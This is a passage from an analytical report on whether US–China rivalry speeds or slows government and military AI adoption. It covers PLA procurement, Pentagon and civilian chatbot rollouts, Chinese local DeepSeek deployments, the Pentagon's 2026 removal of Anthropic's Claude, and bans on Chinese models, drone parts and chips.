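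*PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, has both promoted military AI and warned about its risks. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 of its articles and found predictions of large advantages from AI, along with acknowledgments of malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation. In April 2026 the newspaper urged the PLA to integrate AI faster, citing the American and Israeli campaign against Iran (Liu, 2026, *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*). Two months later it called AI sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they already believe, a "severe threat" (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*).

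The April commentary is relevant to the rivalry because a Chinese military source cites American use of AI as a reason to hurry. But a newspaper commentary does not set deadlines or provide funding. The published doubts are weak evidence that the PLA is adopting AI slowly, since American officers and auditors publish similar ones.

### Software for inexperienced commanders

China last fought a major war in 1979, so few of its officers have commanded troops in combat. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) describes AI as part of an effort to offset this inexperience. Probasco and colleagues similarly suggest that the PLA's distrust of its officers' judgement may lead it to want decision-support systems, which gather and rank information or options for a human who decides. If so, this reason for adopting the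 software mostly doesn't apply to American forces, which have more combat experience.

Lim (2026), a professor of international relations, argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the PLA's own newspaper rejects the idea that AI can replace commanders. Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for relevant terms. The number that explicitly gave human commanders the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, mostly because the newspaper published more articles about AI (2,513, up from 967). As a share of AI coverage, these articles rose only from about 5 to 6 per cent.

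The two positions are easier to reconcile than Lim suggests. Software could give an inexperienced officer three sensible options, and the officer would still make the decision and answer for it. The newspaper recommended something close to this at the end of 2024, when it said that AI should work by "enhancing rather than replacing human agency", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). An official newspaper would also be very unlikely to say that the PLA's officers are incompetent, and Lim accepts that its articles do not reveal what officers privately believe.

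Lim's argument about data is stronger. President Xi Jinping has removed many senior officers, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced that the last two top commanders with substantial operational experience were under investigation. This gives the remaining officers a reason to report good news. If a brigade claims that 90 per cent of its vehicles work when only 60 per cent do, planning software that relies on the report will give the brigade tasks it cannot carry out, and the error may be harder to notice because it comes from a computer. Software that looks for submarines in sonar data avoids this problem because it does not depend on officers' reports.

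*PLA Daily* published 77 articles linking AI to data quality in 2025, up from nine in 2018. It mentioned fabricated data six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. But Lim found no article that linked pressure on officers to bad data in military AI. The editors may not see this link, or they may be unable to print it because it would mean blaming Xi's purges.

PLA units were already requesting decision-support software in 2023 and 2024, before the removals of top leaders in 2026, so the purges do not fully explain the PLA's interest in it.

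### Fast experiments or fast adoption

Some accounts of these purchases treat short schedules as proof that China is moving faster than the United States. According to Hvylya's *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure*, the PLA is experimenting at a pace the American acquisition system cannot match.

The three to six months in many PLA requests cover only the time from signing a contract to completing the project. They exclude the time spent choosing a supplier and any later approval, training or wider distribution. Stanley's figure of 18 months for American software includes both choosing a supplier and authorizing the program.

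The Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements are a fairer comparison. OpenAI's originally ran for about a year, and the Chinese schedules are a quarter to a half as long. This suggests the PLA plans for quicker trials, though its projects may also be much smaller. Nobody outside the PLA knows how many of the Chinese projects finished on time.

Quick trials could still lead to quick adoption. A unit that tests four cheap programs in a year can keep the best one, instead of spending the whole year on a program that may turn out to be unwanted. Probasco and colleagues think the short schedules might help the PLA in this way. But the small budgets also suggest that the PLA expects many of the projects to fail. A program that works in one unit then needs a larger contract, approval for other networks, and people who know how to use it. American forces have often got stuck at this point, in what Plumb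 and Horowitz call the "scaling trap", and the procurement notices don't show whether the PLA has avoided it.

Follow-up purchases would be better evidence. If, for example, one unit bought a trial version of a targeting program in 2024 and ten others ordered it with training and maintenance in 2025, the program probably worked well enough to spread. Sun recommends tracking repeat awards and verified deliveries for this reason. As an ordinary precaution, many PLA requests also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies.

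### No known counterpart to GenAI.mil's figures

No public count of PLA chatbot users appears to exist. The closest Chinese parallels to GenAI.mil are two of the notices that the House committees cited, and both are requests. In an October 2024 notice, 14 months before GenAI.mil opened, the PLA requested Zhipu's GLM for a military office network. According to Mazol, three months after that notice about 80,000 people at the Pentagon were using AI tools that preceded GenAI.mil.

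The May 2026 notice describes a more ambitious project, in which the PLA wanted to run models from four Chinese companies on an internal network with no internet connection and use them to write software and build AI agents. The PLA was still asking for comments on the project. That month the Pentagon reported 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil, where staff could already build simple agents, though only with Google's models. It is unclear how many people the Chinese project was meant to serve.

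On public evidence, the Pentagon is well ahead of the PLA in giving office staff access to a chatbot. The PLA could have opened a similar service without announcing it, but one with a million users would probably leave traces, such as orders for training or articles in *PLA Daily* about how soldiers use it. The quality of the models probably does not explain the difference. The Pentagon told Congress in a December 2025 report that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones during 2024, according to DefenseScoop.

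## Civilian agencies in the United States and China

Civilian agencies are a comparison group for the armed forces. They could buy the same chatbots, and in the United States they answered to the same president, but they did not have to prepare for a war with China. If military pressure sped up adoption, Pentagon staff should have adopted chatbots faster than officials who pay pensions or inspect farms.

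### Chatbots for a dollar or less

In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov, a programme that negotiates with software companies as if the federal government were a single customer. That August it began signing deals for commercial chatbots at nominal prices. OpenAI offered the whole executive branch a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (*Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce*, 2025). Anthropic charged the same, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*, and Google and xAI charged less. The last column of the table comes from a price list that GSA published in late 2026.

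| Company | Deal announced | First price per agency | Terms in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 August 2025 | $1 | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | August 2025 | $1 | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google | 21 August 2025 | $0.47 | $0.47 until February 2027 |
| xAI | 25 September 2025 | $0.42 | $0.42 until March 2027 |

At these prices the companies were subsidising agencies to win them as customers. OpenAI says its standard licence fee is $15 per user per month, so an agency with 10,000 employees would normally pay $1.8 million a year. Since October 2026 OpenAI has charged agencies no licence fee and has instead billed them for what their staff use, at half the usual rate. GSA called this "the next logical step" for agencies moving from trials to regular operations. Under the first deal an agency paid $1 whether or not anyone logged in, so the new bills would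 be much better evidence of adoption if agencies published them.

So far GSA has mostly published figures on access to AI tools. In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, a GSA director, said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to Government Executive's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026). That number almost certainly includes military personnel, because the federal government has only about two million civilian employees outside the postal service. It therefore can't be used as a civilian figure to compare with the Pentagon's.

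FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes Eric Ueland, the deputy director for management at the White House budget office (OMB), as saying in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest agencies reported in 2025 that they had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. He was referring to the 24 agencies covered by a law on federal financial officers. The figure is hard to take literally, because at least six of the 24, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Education, have fewer than 10,000 employees, which leaves at most three quarters that could have done this. He may have been including contractors. Even if the true share was closer to half, many civilian agencies gave large numbers of staff a chatbot in the year that GenAI.mil opened.

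The best civilian figure for regular use is GSA's own. Its deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, said in June 2026 that 70 per cent of GSA's staff regularly used AI, up from 15 per cent at the start of Trump's second term, according to FEDmanager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use*. It is unclear what he meant by "regularly". GSA also claims to have saved 900,000 working hours, but Lynch credited only about 400,000 to automation with AI. The rest came from employees reporting processes that could be improved.

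GSA also runs USAi, a website where federal staff can try models from several companies for chat, coding and summarising documents. It opened in August 2025, free of charge. By June 2026 more than 25 agencies had joined, and GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year, according to MeriTalk. In September GSA began asking agencies to pay a platform fee plus the cost of whatever their staff used, as reported in FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. The number of agencies that stay after the free trial will be better evidence that the tools are useful than the number that joined while it was free.

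### Orders from the budget office

In April 2025 OMB issued two memoranda that still govern civilian agencies' use of AI. The first, M-25-21, directs agencies to speed up their use of AI, publish strategies for removing barriers to it and write a policy on generative AI. It also sets safety requirements for "high-impact" uses, those that serve as a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people, such as who gets a benefit. Agencies must test these systems and assess their impact, and they had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using them. The second, M-25-22, covers purchasing. It requires contract terms on government data and on avoiding dependence on one vendor, and encourages agencies to test products before they buy.

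Both replaced memoranda from the Biden administration but kept much of their structure, including a chief AI officer in each agency. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) draws on interviews with current and former technologists from eight agencies. They said that in many cases White House directives under both presidents had helped them justify experimenting in offices that usually avoid risk. This supports the view that leaders' orders matter, though people who agree to interviews about federal AI projects are probably more enthusiastic than most staff. The memoranda were also weaker orders than Hegseth's, because they were addressed to agency heads, while Hegseth told every employee to start using a particular website.

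Compliance with the safety requirements looks poor. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses deployed by 2025 lacked some required information about safeguards. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial reconstruction of OMB's data, lists completed testing for only 45 of 445 high-impact systems and no answer for 318. Agencies had to answer only for systems in full use, so many of those blanks may be legitimate. An agency could also have tested a system without reporting it.

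Most of the high-impact systems belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Department of Justice, which have no military rival, yet their safeguards are also poorly documented. The first view predicts that rivalry will weaken testing in the armed forces, but weak oversight of AI at the Pentagon is good evidence of this only if it is clearly worse than at agencies like these.

### What the inventories count

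US civilian agencies publish annual inventories of their AI "use cases", which are specific tasks for which they use or plan to use AI. The number of listed use cases grew fivefold between 2023 and 2025, but much of the growth came from changes in reporting.

| Inventory | Use cases | Problem with the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | Only 21 agencies took part |
| 2024, first version | 1,757 | Several agencies struggled to meet the deadline |
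| 2024, revised | 2,133 | A clearer definition of research had cut some agencies' totals |
| 2025 | 3,611 | NASA added research projects it had not listed before |

The number of AI use cases reported by US agencies grew by 69 per cent from 2024 to 2025, based on the revised 2024 total. The most common error is to use the first version of the 2024 total instead, as Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) does when it reports growth of 105 per cent. NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the increase from the revised total, because it went from 18 use cases to 425. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that this came from more comprehensive reporting rather than any major change in how the agency used AI. The total for the other agencies rose by about 51 per cent.

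Incomplete and inaccurate reporting also distorted earlier totals. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* for 2024 has 241 entries, about 16 times as many as the year before, following new guidance to make inventories more complete. At the end of 2023, GAO told 15 agencies to correct or complete their inventories.

Most listed uses are not in operation. Of the 3,611 in the 2025 inventory, agencies had deployed 1,040, were piloting 440, had not yet begun to use 1,479 and had retired 314. The other 338 had no recognised stage. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, which equals the total for those two stages plus the 338. Agencies had deployed 29 per cent of the listed uses if none of the 338 was in operation, and 38 per cent if all of them were. Some of the deployed uses may be authorised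 tools that nobody has opened.

The number of AI uses in operation has still grown a great deal. GAO's 2023 audit found about 1,200 uses, of which agencies had put just over 200 into practice, according to Digital Watch's *Government accountability office report reveals extensive use of AI*. The 2025 inventory lists 1,040 deployed uses, about five times as many. The definitions differ, but changes in reporting probably affect this comparison less than the comparison of totals, because much of the confusion was over research and planned projects.

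The inventories are worst at measuring chatbot use. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. An agency where 50 people draft letters with a chatbot can therefore make the same entry as one where 50,000 do. This saves paperwork, but a successful rollout to a whole department may add nothing to the total.

GAO examined generative AI separately, and its figures are more useful because it asked agencies to confirm which entries qualified. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that 11 civilian agencies had 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024, although 57 per cent of the 2024 uses were still ideas or in development. This growth came before the one-dollar deals, the 2025 memoranda and Trump's return to office. The Pentagon spent most of the same period studying generative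 AI through Task Force Lima. Civilian agencies do not seem to have been slower to start than the Pentagon, at least in those years.

### Familiar delays and unrequested chatbots

Civilian agencies face many of the same delays as the Pentagon. Senior VA leaders told GAO that ordinary contracts could take two years to award, with approval alone taking up to a year, and that by then what the agency bought was no longer innovative. Officials at GSA, NASA and VA reported delays in getting federal security approval for cloud services. In GAO's 2025 audit, officials at ten of 12 agencies, one of them the Pentagon, said that existing federal policies, such as those on privacy and cybersecurity, could hold up generative AI.

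Skilled staff are scarce as well. Brookings found that only about 1,600 of the 56,000 technical jobs the government had advertised since 2016 explicitly mentioned AI skills. Since the start of 2025, the government had advertised just 160 full-time jobs that required AI expertise. Brookings also suggests that staff may have become more hesitant about AI because the Department of Government Efficiency linked it to job cuts, which were one of the administration's reasons for adopting it.

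Vendors sometimes got around the slow purchasing process. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) describes how GSA bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment and received a chatbot it had not asked for. GAO says that agencies can get new features sooner this way, but that without contract terms for AI they risk unexpected costs and a gradual loss of accuracy. A case like this can be explained by the company adding AI to a product GSA was already buying, without reference to a military threat or presidential order.

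GAO reviewed purchases by four agencies, including the Pentagon, and found that none was systematically recording what it learned from them. One agency could therefore spend months discovering that a contract needs a certain clause on data rights while another left out the same clause. All four agreed to start recording these lessons systematically.

### DeepSeek in Chinese local government

Chinese local governments and police forces began installing DeepSeek's models in February 2025, weeks after the company released R1. Cities could download the model for free, so they did not need to wait for a national contract. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that China's leaders, apparently surprised by their developers' success, encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster.

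As with the PLA's interest in DeepSeek, the timing fits poorly with the idea that fear of falling behind drives deployment. Chinese leaders had the most reason to fear this after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when China had nothing comparable. The rush to deploy came more than two years later, when a Chinese company had caught up and officials were more confident, though fear may have been one reason for funding Chinese models in the meantime.

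The Cyberspace Administration of China and the country's main economic planning agency published the clearest official account of what the systems are for, *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, on 10 October 2025. The guidelines encourage government offices at every level to use large models to speed up paperwork, make surveillance more effective and predict events such as natural disasters and market swings. They list approved purposes but do not show how many offices have such systems or how well the systems work. A model that drafts replies to residents' complaints is also much easier to install than one that can forecast floods.

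Evidence on the police is thinner. Cheung and Lau's study of DeepSeek covers public security systems as well as the PLA, but its procurement records have the same limits for both.

By October Beijing was trying to restrain local governments as well as encourage them. The guidelines advise against adopting models indiscriminately. According to China Daily (2025), under the guidelines cities should follow their province's plans, and counties should reuse the models and computing power of higher levels of government. The guidelines also warn against "digital formalism". In Chinese politics, formalism means going through the motions to please superiors, for example by announcing a new AI assistant that nobody needs. Some local governments had probably installed DeepSeek for show, since the central government would otherwise have had little reason to issue this warning, but there are no good figures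 on how many.

The advice to share systems also makes counts of installations or local announcements a poor measure of adoption. Suppose 80 counties in a province each have their own copy of DeepSeek, with 20 regular users apiece. If the province replaces these copies with one shared service that 10,000 officials use, installations fall from 80 to one while the number of users grows more than sixfold.

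It is too early to credit "AI Plus" with much in government offices. The State Council issued the policy in August 2025, half a year after the DeepSeek installations began, so it cannot have caused them. Its targets for 2027 and 2030 cover government, but Beijing does not appear to have published a national count of officials who use AI or a baseline for measuring progress. The October guidelines are the most concrete sign of how Beijing wants offices to carry out the policy. They are a "basic reference" for departments (CSET's translation), and there is no evidence yet of whether counties have followed them.

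Domestic politics explains the local rush at least as well as rivalry with the United States does. A county official who installs a celebrated Chinese model soon after national leaders praise AI can expect credit for it, whether or not it helps China compete. National pride may have added to the appeal, since DeepSeek was celebrated partly for its success against American companies.

### Growth compared with the Pentagon's

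The available figures allow a rough comparison of office AI in GSA and the Pentagon over almost the same months.

| Measure | GSA | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Users in January 2025 | 15% of staff, "regularly" | 80,000 people, or 2–3% |
| Regular users in mid to late 2026 | 70% of staff | About 500,000 people, or 17%, nearly every day |
| Growth | Almost fivefold | About sixfold |

The growth rates are similar, though the Pentagon started from a much lower base and its figure of 80,000 may not have been a count of regular users. The share of staff using AI regularly rose by 55 percentage points at GSA and about 15 at the Pentagon. Part of this gap may come from different definitions, since an official who uses a chatbot twice a week might count as a regular user at GSA but not in the Pentagon's figure. The share of Pentagon staff who had ever logged in to GenAI.mil was 57 per cent, still below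 GSA's share of regular users.

GSA is an unusual civilian agency. It negotiates the government's AI deals, so it has an interest in showing that the products are useful, and most of its people work in offices. The Pentagon's workforce includes mechanics and infantry soldiers who may rarely need to draft a document. Comparing GSA's contract officers with the Pentagon's would be fairer, but neither organisation has published such a comparison. Other civilian agencies may have done much worse than GSA. Brookings found that small agencies listed an average of four AI uses in 2024 and five in 2025, while large agencies went from 114 to 211.

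The civilian lead is even larger when measured by number of use cases, but that comparison is misleading. The Pentagon had 378 AI use cases in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on responsible AI in the department. Civilian agencies listed almost ten times as many in 2025. However, GenAI.mil, which had more than a million users by February 2026, might count as only one of the Pentagon's 378.

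The Pentagon also did not clearly get access to AI models earlier than civilian agencies. Civilian agencies could order ChatGPT from August 2025, more than a year before it reached GenAI.mil, although some may have taken months to order and approve it. The Pentagon was faster with Gemini, which it offered to its whole workforce less than four months after GSA announced the deal with Google.

Commercial supply and orders from senior officials explain the growth of office chatbots better than military pressure does. If military pressure had added much, the Pentagon should have adopted them faster than civilian agencies, and there is no sign that it did. The same comparison isn't possible for targeting software or drones, because civilian agencies have little that resembles them.

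### Race language in civilian programmes

Civilian agencies are a flawed control group for measuring the effect of US–China rivalry on AI deployment, because they were also part of the race. When GSA announced its agreement with xAI, the head of its purchasing service, Josh Gruenbaum, said that wide access to advanced models was essential to Trump's promise that "America will win the global AI race" (GSA, 2025). GSA launched USAi explicitly to support the AI Action Plan, and OMB listed economic competitiveness and national security among the purposes of M-25-21.

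Comparing AI use in civilian and military offices can detect only the extra effect of being a military organisation. Suppose 30 per cent of staff in both would use AI without any talk of a race, and the race raises this to 50 per cent in both. An analyst would find no difference between the two groups and might wrongly conclude that rivalry had no effect. The comparison cannot rule out that the White House would have pushed AI less hard everywhere if China had been further behind.

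The race with China only partly explains the civilian programmes. GSA and OMB also promised lower costs and better services, and Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026) quotes GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, describing the deals as a way to buy AI for experiments on low-risk tasks. The ninefold growth in generative AI projects also came before the administration declared its race in the Action Plan. But Biden's officials had wanted AI to strengthen American competitiveness too, so the rivalry was already present in 2023 and 2024.

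Governments outside the rivalry are a better control group, and the Public First survey suggests that American civil servants would probably have adopted chatbots in large numbers without a Chinese competitor, though perhaps some months later. The American inventories cannot show whether the rivalry sped up adoption, because agencies list when each use began but not when someone first asked for it.

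## Where rivalry has slowed adoption

Rivalry can slow adoption as well as speed it up. A government that fears a rival may ban its own agencies from using the rival's products, and may stop its companies from selling the rival what it needs. These delays can be attributed to rivalry only if officials would not have caused them without the rival. The best-documented interruption to American military AI mostly fails that test, because although the Pentagon removed Anthropic's model Claude from its networks in 2026 as a threat to national security, the removal arose from a dispute within the United States.

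### The two uses Anthropic ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

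In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. For example, an agency might lawfully hold records on millions of people, too many for its staff to read, but a model could read them all.

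The Pentagon answered that the law and elected leaders should decide what the military does. It would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to how the military had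 used Claude, and said the two limits covered broad areas of use rather than operational decisions.

A commander can plan around a written limit much more easily than a phone call in the middle of an operation. If Anthropic wanted only written limits, the Pentagon could have used another company's model for the two prohibited purposes. But it would then have kept a supplier that had refused a term Hegseth wanted in every AI contract, and other suppliers might have asked for their own limits.

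### An order to remove Claude on the eve of war

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

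Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order. American forces kept using Claude inside Maven during the phase-out, so the Pentagon was relying in combat on a product it had just called a security risk. The war also helped the Pentagon in court. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

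Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude before the six months were up. GSA removed it from its USAi website immediately, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of that week. MeriTalk reported that a federal judge in California blocked the wider ban in late March, which let civilian agencies use Claude again while the case continued. The interruption may have lasted only weeks, although some agencies may have been slow to restore access.

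### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. The older law, passed in 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

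By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not change a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had installed it. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael had written to Amodei about a possible contract, "I think we are very close here." She agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

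The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law does not require a bad motive. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

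Katsas accepted that Anthropic might be unable to alter an installed model, but said the Pentagon would soon need a newer one, and Anthropic shapes each new version through training. He had raised this at the hearing in May, saying that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The point is fair, but it applies to every AI company. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version of Claude before approving it, which gives them a chance to notice unwanted changes.

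Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deliberately subversive acts, since it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under the 2018 law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request and warned that the ruling threatened all defence contractors, as Vincent reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider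 decision* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What removal and replacement cost in time

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
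| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | 0 |
| 17 March | Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon needs more than a month to start the move | 18 |
| 27 August | The six-month phase-out ends | 181 |
| Early September | The Pentagon's own 180-day limit for removal expires | About 186 |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90 per cent of the classified work has moved | 195 |
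| 30 September | Michael's target for the rest | 215 |

The Pentagon missed its deadline for removing Claude, but not by much if Michael is right. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", which would mean the move took at most four or five months, during a war.

This was faster than some contractors had expected. Joe Saunders, chief executive of RunSafe Security, had said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). He may have meant whole systems, while the Pentagon mostly needed to change the model inside systems it had already approved. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining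 the people who rely on them takes much longer.

Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so in March it was having to rebuild parts of the software. One official said staff were using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets by hand, work they had previously given to Claude. Developers faced losing the AI agents they had made. Some users delayed the change because they expected the two sides to settle.

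Michael's 90 per cent probably counts systems that had switched to another model. It does not measure how long staff took to work as well with the new models as they had with Claude, and the Pentagon has published no figures on that. Michael said the change had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found Grok much faster than both. In March an IT contractor had called Claude the best and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The two were speaking six months apart about different versions, and Michael had helped to bring about the change.

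Claude's absence from GenAI.mil is easier to trace to the dispute. Claude was authorized for Impact Level 5 in June 2025, six months before the platform opened, so the kind of security review that probably delayed ChatGPT can hardly explain it. Vincent, writing about the platform's expansion, reports that the dispute over limits derailed the plan to add Claude. Staff had Gemini in the meantime, so the dispute only reduced their choice of chatbots.

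The dispute may also have sped up some adoption. The Pentagon had depended on a single company's model for its most sensitive work, which Michael called a mistake even without the dispute. It has now authorised eight companies, so it should be able to replace one more quickly if that company falls behind or refuses a contract term. But the Pentagon could have added those companies without removing Claude.

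### Why this was mainly a domestic dispute

China had little to do with the removal. Trump accused Anthropic of being a "radical left" company that wanted to dictate how the military fights, and Hegseth accused it of arrogance and of seeking a veto over operations. Neither mentioned China in the announcements. In his four-page memorandum, Michael justified the designation mainly by Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations and its power over its own models. The courts disagreed about whether the government was motivated by a dispute over a contract term or by the company's criticism, but both motives are domestic.

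Rivalry may have contributed indirectly. Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" terms in the same January strategy that called for faster AI adoption, and fear of falling behind China may have made him less willing to accept limits. But he could have insisted that no company restrict the armed forces even without a Chinese competitor, so rivalry was at most a secondary cause.

Claude's supplier wanted to rule out two uses on grounds of reliability, while the buyer wanted no limits beyond the law. If this had been ordinary caution, the agency itself would have doubted Claude's reliability and either tested it further or stopped using it for risky tasks.

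The episode also counts against the idea that rivalry overrides other concerns. Sullivan cites the use of Claude in Iran as a sign of how readily armed forces adopt AI, and it does show that commanders valued the model. But Trump and Hegseth put control over the supplier ahead of uninterrupted use. They had ordered Claude's removal the day before the war began, and they went ahead with it even though staff warned that it would lose them time.

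### Bans on Chinese models and drone parts

Rivalry is a much clearer cause of the American bans on Chinese models. Agencies have barred staff from using models such as DeepSeek's on government devices because they fear that China could obtain the data or influence the answers. Some of this is ordinary caution, since an agency would probably stop its staff from pasting internal documents into any foreign company's website. But a downloaded model need not send anything to China, so a ban on that use depends more on distrust of the developer.

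The bans probably delayed American agencies little. Chinese local governments were installing DeepSeek's models about ten months before most Pentagon staff got GenAI.mil, but a lack of Chinese models did not cause the Pentagon's delay, because agencies could have used American models in those months. A ban would matter more to an office that needed a cheap model to run on its own computers and could find no American one as good.

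Limits on Chinese drone components are more costly, because American factories cannot quickly replace the Chinese suppliers of motors, batteries and other parts. One manufacturer has said that the limits make American production about 100 times more expensive. That seems too high for a complete drone, since a $1,000 drone of the kind used in Ukraine would then cost $100,000, as much as a Switchblade. The manufacturer may have meant particular parts or very small production runs, and any company in its position would gain from looser rules or subsidies.

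Even a much smaller price increase would slow the spread of drones through the armed forces. A billion dollars buys a million drones at $1,000 each, but only 100,000 at $10,000. The first units might get their drones just as early, while the rest would have to wait for another budget. Any delay from higher prices is hard to separate from the delays caused by Replicator's other problems.

Limits on Chinese parts slow American drone production now but reduce the risk of losing it during a war. If American drones depended on Chinese motors, China could cut off the supply at the start of a war over Taiwan, when the Pentagon would most need replacements. The delay will be worthwhile only if American factories can expand before their output is needed.

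### Chip controls and the Chinese military

The United States also tries to slow China's adoption directly. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips for training and running AI, many of them made by the American company Nvidia. It has since partly relaxed the policy. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

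PLA units have kept looking for Nvidia chips. McFaul and Bresnick describe hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware. In July 2024 one unit asked for ten million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. A core hour is one processor core working for an hour, so the job would take 1,000 cores almost 14 months. In May 2025 a research laboratory requested 16 H100s, which US export controls cover, to model radar and heat signatures with the help of DeepSeek and Qwen models. Two months later another request was for a server with H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

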